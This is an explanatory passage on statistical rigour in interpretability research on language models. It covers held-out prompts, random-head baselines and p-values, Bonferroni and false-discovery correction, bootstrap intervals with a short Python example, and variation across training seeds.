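Testing heads on held-out prompts guards against selecting ones that ranked highly by luck. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The largest estimate will still be about 0.08 on average, but that head's estimate will fall back towards 0 on new prompts. The new prompts should differ in more than the names, for instance by using templates that weren't used to select the heads. The two sets can easily overlap. Gupta and colleagues report that two in ten of their held-out errors in Llama had also been used to choose the heads.

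A comparison with random heads from the same layers also needs enough random sets. If $n$ random sets include $b$ with an effect at least as large as the selected heads', the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{n + 1}$$

With ten random sets, $p$ can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the effect of the selected heads. Reaching 0.05 takes at least nineteen sets. The spread of the random results matters as well as their mean. On a task of continuing sequences such as weekdays, Xu's five selected heads in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy by 38 points, against an average of 21 for random heads. But the changes for the random sets ranged from −73 to +1 points, because some sets included very early heads that are close to essential for the model. For the same reason, a difference is safer to report than a ratio. Xu describes OLMoE's name movers as 34 times as important as random heads, but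 the random average was only −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5.1, so another ten draws could give a very different ratio.

Random sets can also contain the component under study. Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers between two training stages of Tulu-3-8B, which moved the model's response to cues most of the way from one stage's level to the other's. Some random sets of layers moved it just as far, but those sets included layer 17, which contains the most important writer head. They reported that their original test had failed, which makes their second test more convincing. For the second test, they wrote down new rules and drew 20 random sets without layer 17. Each set moved the response by less than 30% of the difference between the stages.

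Testing many heads also calls for a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 144 ≈ 0.00035 for GPT-2 small, so a head's effect has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero. Wessel's permutation test serves the same purpose and loses less sensitivity when the effects of different heads are correlated. For a first screening, it is often enough to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected heads.

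A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is, so each effect needs an interval. The bootstrap gives one by resampling the prompt pairs. In this code, `clean_ld`, `corrupt_ld` and `patched_ld` are NumPy arrays with one logit difference per held-out pair:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n, effects = len(clean_ld), []
for _ in range(10_000):
    i = rng.integers(n, size=n)                # resample pairs
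    corrupted = corrupt_ld[i].mean()
    effects.append((patched_ld[i].mean() - corrupted)
                   / (clean_ld[i].mean() - corrupted))
print(np.percentile(effects, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

If the prompts come from 15 templates, resampling whole templates is better than resampling individual prompts, because prompts from the same template tend to give similar results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers formal tests for whole circuits, and none of the tests requires searching through all possible circuits.

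Confidence intervals matter most for claims that something has no effect. In Smithline and Mascioli's experiment, a random choice of expert gave 49.1% and a learned choice gave 44.3% (p ≈ 0.56), and they conclude that learning contributed nothing detectable. But with five seeds per condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −14 to +23 points, so learning could still account for a sizeable part of the shift.

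Testing more prompts narrows the interval for one trained model but doesn't show whether the result holds for another. A claim about GPT-2 small as released can be tested on that model alone, but a claim about models of that design requires several training runs, each counted as one observation. With five runs, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the mean. Researchers don't always have to train the models themselves. They can use the Stanford copies of GPT-2 small or the models from PolyPythias, a project cited by Bali and colleagues that trained several small Pythia models from nine seeds.
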